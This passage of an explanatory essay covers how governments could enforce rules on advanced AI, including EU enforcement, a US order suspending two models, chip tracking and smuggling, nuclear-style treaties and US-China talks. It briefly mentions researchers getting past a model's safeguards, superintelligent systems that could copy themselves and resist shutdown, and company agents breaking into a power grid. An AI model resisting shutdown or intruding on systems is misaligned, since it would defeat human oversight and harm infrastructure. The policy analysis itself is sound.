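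The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also restrict access to a model in the EU, or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

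The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies above a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €400 million, 3% is €12 million, so the maximum is €15 million. For one with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Even the largest possible fine is only about 11 days' turnover for a big company, so losing the market may be the bigger threat. If the larger company makes €1 billion a year in profit from the EU and following the Act costs it €200 million, it will probably comply, since leaving would cost five times as much. But if it made only €50 million a year in a smaller country that imposed equally expensive rules of its own, it would do better to leave. A small country can avoid this by copying the EU's rules, because a company that already follows them in Europe can follow them elsewhere at little extra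 cost.

A government can't use access to its market as leverage over a developer that sells nothing there. A group that publishes model weights from abroad and has no European customers or assets could ignore both the rules and the fine. The Act also might not have covered the agent in the Medicare case, even if the portal had been French, because duties on general-purpose models generally begin when a company puts a model on the market. If OpenAI used a purely internal model, it could argue that it had never put that model on the market.

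### The EU's record so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Some went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

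Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those the Commission contacted, so the Act has some reach in practice. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not found anyone in breach. Mätzler's account of 2 December also describes requests rather than penalties. The AI Office has set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

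Four months is too short to judge the Act by its fines, since a fair investigation of a large company may take longer. The small staff is a better reason for doubt. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. With four people spending three months on each evaluation, the unit could complete 36 a year if it did nothing else. That might be enough for the few leading developers, but not for every modified version of their models.

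Other parts of the Act are only starting to apply. The duties for high-risk uses begin in December 2027 at the earliest, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. A ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta, under another law, what they were doing to keep such apps off their services (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). Most people reach these apps through a few app stores and search engines, though the makers may be numerous and hard to find.

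### When the home state cuts off users abroad

Enforcement is much easier for the country where a developer is based, as the United States showed in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released its newest model in two versions: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of approved partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

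Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

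The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past some of Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find them too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, foreign attackers could still use other models to find such flaws despite the order.

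On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable's users around the world regained access the next day. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported technique and promised the government earlier access to future models.

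The order took effect within hours because American officials could punish Anthropic if it disobeyed. It reached every country where people used the models, without needing any foreign government's consent. Officials had aimed the order at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

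A hospital in Australia that relied on Fable would have lost access to it because of a decision in Washington, and could not have appealed to an Australian court. Other countries may respond by favouring models that nobody can withdraw, such as open-weight models or models they develop themselves. If they do, a future American order will affect fewer users.

### Are AI rules like drug laws and tax laws?

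Martin Rees compares global rules for new technology with drug and tax laws, which people evade worldwide. Drug and tax laws fail in different ways, and tax evasion has become harder in at least one respect.

Drug laws have to deal with a huge number of small producers, sellers and buyers. The United Nations estimates that roughly 300 million people use illegal drugs each year. When police close one laboratory, another can replace it. Tax authorities once had a similar problem with money that people hid abroad. Then more than 100 countries and territories agreed to make their banks report foreigners' accounts and to send the reports automatically to the owners' tax authorities. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore evasion by individuals had fallen by about two-thirds in ten years. Multinational companies still shift large profits to tax havens,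 but mostly by using gaps in the law rather than by hiding the money.

As with taxes, a rule can work worldwide when the people it targets depend on a limited number of businesses that governments can find. It can be useful even if it doesn't work perfectly. If every country would otherwise host an equal share of AI-assisted fraud, and 95% of countries suppress it, they prevent 95% of the harm.

Rees's worry applies much better to harm that needs only one failure. Suppose 30 states each enforce a rule with 95% reliability, and their failures are independent. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so at least one probably fails. For a 95% chance that they all succeed, each state would need to be about 99.8% reliable. Real failures aren't independent, which can make matters worse because a company or criminal looking for a lenient state will deliberately choose the weakest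 of the 30.

### Where a few suppliers are enough

If everyone who wanted a dangerous ability had to get it from companies in three of the 30 states, only those three would have to enforce the rule. If each enforced it with the same 95% reliability, all three would succeed about 86% of the time.

The most advanced AI is closer to this case than biotechnology is. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, train the leading models in large data centres, and even fewer suppliers provide the specialised chips, so Rees's comparison is too pessimistic for these models at present. But a chokepoint helps only if the state that controls it wants to enforce the rule. Agreement may also be difficult even when few states are involved, because three rivals may find it harder to trust one another than 30 friendly states would.

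Chokepoints can also disappear as computing gets cheaper. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, though the rate could plausibly be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. At the threefold rate, it would cost about $37,000, still within reach of many small organisations. Hanson concludes that regulators would have to cover more and more countries and ordinary computers, until they needed something like a world government.

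That conclusion follows if the aim is to stop anyone from ever getting a particular ability. A government might only want, for example, to delay a new hacking ability until hospitals and banks have repaired the flaws it can find. Controlling a few companies could be enough for that, but only until open models gain the same ability, which may take just a few months.

Once somebody publishes a model's weights, controlling it looks much more like controlling drugs. Anyone with suitable hardware can supply more copies, and a single lenient country can host them for the rest of the world. The best time to enforce a rule is before release, while one developer has the only copy. After that, a government can act against misuse on its own territory and make its own systems harder to attack. For example, Australia's minister for government services has asked officials to move the Medicare statistics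 from their outdated portal to a better-protected one, a step that requires no other country's cooperation.

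## Could international agreements keep powerful AI under control?

A country with lenient AI rules can undermine other countries' rules if it earns more from hosting developers than it loses from the harm they cause. An international agreement is meant to change that incentive. It needs a limit that all sides interpret the same way, a way to check compliance, a response to breaches, and a reason for rivals to join. Two governments could sign a ban on "dangerous AI" and then disagree about which models it covers. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations is much cruder, but inspectors would know what to look for.

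### Why rivals race

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to slow their most advanced AI work or race ahead. The payoffs below are invented, and the first number in each pair is A's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B slows, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 4 each, although each would get 8 if both slowed.

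Suppose that both states have agreed to slow, and that inspectors catch cheating early with probability p. The other state then goes back to racing, which leaves the cheater with 4. Cheating yields 10 − 6p on average, so keeping the agreement is better if p is above one third. Inspection can therefore work without being perfect. But it doesn't get the agreement started, because a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

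Inspectors need to be much better if the prize is bigger. If racing alone were worth 100 instead of 10, they would have to catch about 96% of cheats. President Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*.

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. If both governments in a treaty believed that, neither would want to cheat, even without inspectors. Much of the disagreement about treaties is about whether the winner of a race to build superintelligent AI could control it.

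### What inspectors could count

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, want governments to be able to jointly halt dangerous AI work. Their paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), treats compute as the main point at which governments could intervene, because chips are easier to track than model weights or training methods. A developer can copy weights in hours, and a few people can remember a better training method without writing it down.

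A few dozen highly advanced factories make AI chips, and most of the chips go to a few countries and companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Large training runs are also hard to hide completely. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, and perhaps 40% of that during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 of these chips about 96 days. They would draw 21 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 17,000 American homes. Inspectors could compare the manufacturer's sales records with the chips in the building, and the electricity bill with the owner's account of the work. But an ordinary data centre or a factory could also draw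 21 megawatts, so inspectors would need the right to go inside.

Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. The same chips can train a model, improve a finished one, or answer customers' questions, and an agreement might forbid only some of these uses. Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that could help and rate the readiness of the technology for each.

| Readiness | Measures | Examples |
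|---|---|---|
| High: no technological obstacle | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, confirming that a chip factory has closed |
| Medium: needs significant work | 12 | Gathering chips in a few registered data centres, protecting weights from theft |
| Low: no working prototype | 8 | Chips that report their location or enforce limits on their own use, monitoring home computers |

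These grades cover technology, not politics, and Barnett and colleagues call them preliminary. Governments could start counting chips now, but they don't yet have a reliable way to check remotely what each chip is calculating. Most of the halt plans Barnett and colleagues compare depend on at least one measure in the bottom row.

One of their own plans avoids the problem by stopping the production of new AI chips. Rival states could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had closed. But existing chips would keep running. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If that forecast is right, a moratorium that took two years to negotiate would leave ten times as much compute in use as an immediate one.

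### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which gives some evidence of how well governments can track them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's AI compute.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000, though courts haven't tested most of these allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. To account for hidden smuggling, Epoch AI's central guess was that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025) was around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, close to Epoch AI's 169,000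 for that year. Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so this agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would give.

Trade records provide separate evidence. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also identifies direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes as a likely route.

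A detection rate of a quarter would fall short of the one third needed in the example above. But treaty inspectors could do better than American customs officials, who have no right to enter a Chinese data centre, and China has no law against selling the chips that the United States has restricted. A treaty could change both. Its inspectors would still start without knowing how many chips each country had, and 660,000 chips are enough for 22 secret clusters of 30,000.

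Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. Operators must also find out who ultimately owns their customers.

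At today's efficiency, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is strict. But if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then three years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 16 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which is the problem Robin Hanson described. A limit on training also doesn't restrict models that already exist, some of which can copy themselves and run on a single chip.

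Barnett and colleagues accept this, and say governments may also have to ban some research into more efficient methods, restrict the release of weights, and perhaps monitor home computers.

Export controls may also make a later agreement harder to check. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so China still depends heavily on foreign designs. In January, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for some chips. It caps shipments of each product to China at half of those to American customers. But China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it may buy under licence, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says is because it is trying to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions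 should involve humans, Bessent says*). If it succeeds, foreign sales records will no longer help inspectors count its chips.

### An agency modelled on nuclear inspections

In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international body with exclusive control of nuclear power, from raw materials to power stations. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is based on a more modest bargain, in which states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and accept checks that they aren't using it for weapons.

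In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency on the same model. He would leave most risks to industry standards, which can change faster than laws. The agency would coordinate enforcement of a few "red lines", such as bans on weaponised AI and on AI that nobody can contain, but states would do most of the enforcing.

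Chesterman doubts that companies would respect those lines on their own. Almost all the biologists who agreed on guidelines for DNA research in 1975 worked for public institutions, and most of the leading researchers could meet in one place. AI developers are more scattered and compete with one another. He also expects that some harmful AI systems will be impossible to trace to any one country, so a national regulator may not know that a case is its responsibility.

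The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses:

- Browne points out that a nuclear weapon can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, whereas a superintelligent system could do all three.
- Nobody can download uranium the way they can download an open-weight model.
- Most reactor fuel is 3–5% enriched and weapons-grade uranium about 90%, so a measurement can tell them apart. Permitted and forbidden training look much the same from outside a data centre.
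- The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the others gave up the option. An agreement on the most advanced AI has to restrict the leaders first.

The comparison with nuclear agreements works best for chip factories, which, like uranium enrichment plants, are expensive, conspicuous and few. It is weakest for the response to breaches. The IAEA can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves, so the main penalty would probably be that the other side stopped complying. *Superintelligence Strategy*, one of the plans Barnett and colleagues examine, would go further by having states threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects, but a mistaken accusation could then start a conflict.

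### A ban, or a slower pace

Browne wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that people can develop it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Under the plan, Britain would ban it at home first, then build a coalition for a worldwide ban. But about 82% of recent AI compute has gone to the United States and China, so a coalition without them would leave out most of it.

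A ban also needs a measurable limit, because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, another of the plans Barnett and colleagues compare, addresses this by combining a 20-year ban with licences for training above set amounts of compute. It would also ban AI that improves itself.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that contains his botnet forecast, asks developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out how he would do it:

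1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and training methods and to report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

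Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Amodei considers the third step much harder than the others, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Meanwhile, he wants tighter controls on chips for China and better protection against model theft, so that a slowdown doesn't let China pull ahead.

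The time that the first two steps could gain by themselves is limited by American companies' lead over Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is eight months, and the American companies slow to half speed while the Chinese continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 16 months. In that time, the American companies make eight months' worth of progress, so safety researchers gain eight months. Amodei believes even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. To gain that much, the companies would need a longer lead or an agreement with China.

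Chip controls could lengthen the lead, but they also give China a reason to distrust any proposal to slow down. Amodei's company would benefit commercially from a slowdown that preserved its position, and it was preparing to go public when he wrote the essay. These interests are a reason to have outsiders design the limits, though they don't make his argument wrong. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, covers principles for legislation and what Anthropic is doing voluntarily to follow them.

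### What governments have agreed

None of the existing arrangements limits how powerful an AI system may become.

| Arrangement | What it commits anyone to do |
|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Keep a line open, with no published rule on when to use it |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Keep people involved in military decisions, but only by word of mouth |
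| First report of the UN scientific panel, 2026 | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI, if a state ratifies it |

The White House announced a US-China "super intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel after President Xi Jinping's visit in September. Its fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

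The channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might prevent China from treating the intrusion as a military attack. The two sides could agree on the channel probably because it doesn't require either of them to slow down or admit inspectors.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" but gave no details.

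Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's official news agency quoted a more general statement by Xi, that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

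In the same interview, Bessent described a weaker promise, that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. One officer could approve an operation and leave software to choose every target, which would satisfy this promise but not the first. "Major" is also undefined. Even a precise promise would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The plans don't contradict the understanding, but they make the missing definitions more important.

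The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025 to assess evidence on AI for all governments. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, so its definition of loss of control isn't binding. A shared definition would still help negotiators, because they need to agree on what counts as a loss of control before they can agree to report one.

The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, requires states to assess AI's risks to human rights and to give people harmed by AI a way to seek redress. States must also consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. But the convention excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. It also lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. The convention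 could help someone whom a government's software had treated unfairly, but it would do little to limit the training of a dangerous model. The United States signed it in 2024 but won't be bound unless it ratifies it, and China took no part in the negotiations.

### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration argues that keeping American companies ahead in AI is the country's best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. It also fears losing AI's economic benefits, and Trump has ruled out any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, says dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance". One reasonable argument for this position is that a democracy's companies and press would probably expose a breach of a slowdown agreement, while an authoritarian government might hide one. The agreement could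 therefore restrain the democracy more.

China's government objects for a different reason. It has long regarded American chip controls as an attempt to hold back China's development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a new organisation for international cooperation. A freeze at current levels would leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China. Equal limits would let China catch up, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. Negotiators would have to find a ratio between these two that both governments could defend at home.

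In a Financial Times column reprinted by The Irish Times, Martin Wolf concludes that AI is definitely dangerous and that governments should try to regulate it but will probably fail. He still suggests that the United States and China negotiate some sort of AI disarmament treaty. These views are consistent if a failed attempt does little damage. A 10% chance of preventing a $10 trillion loss is worth $1 trillion on average, far more than any inspection agency would cost. The more serious danger is that one side slows down while the other secretly continues, so the agreement should begin with limits that inspectors can already check.

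The history of nuclear weapons partly supports both Wolf's pessimism and his proposal. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, yet in 1987 they agreed to destroy a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and the 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating. Governments may not have 23 years to reach a first agreement on AI.

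### Could the authority itself be abused?

Some of the measures for enforcing a halt would also be useful to a repressive government. Barnett and colleagues list tracking the whereabouts of important researchers, monitoring their computers, and building switches into data centres to turn off the chips. They acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that governments would need even more intrusive controls if they waited until dangerous systems were in use. That is plausible, since a few large data centres are easier to supervise than millions of personal computers, but it doesn't show that the authority could be trusted with these powers.

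An agency that could only inspect and report, as the IAEA does, would have less power to abuse, but it couldn't stop a dangerous training run by itself. If governments wanted an international off switch, they could divide control so that, for example, at least three of five states had to agree before it was used. Suppose each state would agree to an abusive shutdown 10% of the time. If they decided independently, at least three would agree less than 1% of the time. If each would support a justified shutdown 80% of the time, at least three would do so about 94% of the time.

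Those figures depend heavily on the states deciding independently. Five close allies might all support the same abuse, so the arrangement would protect people better if rivals also held some of the keys.
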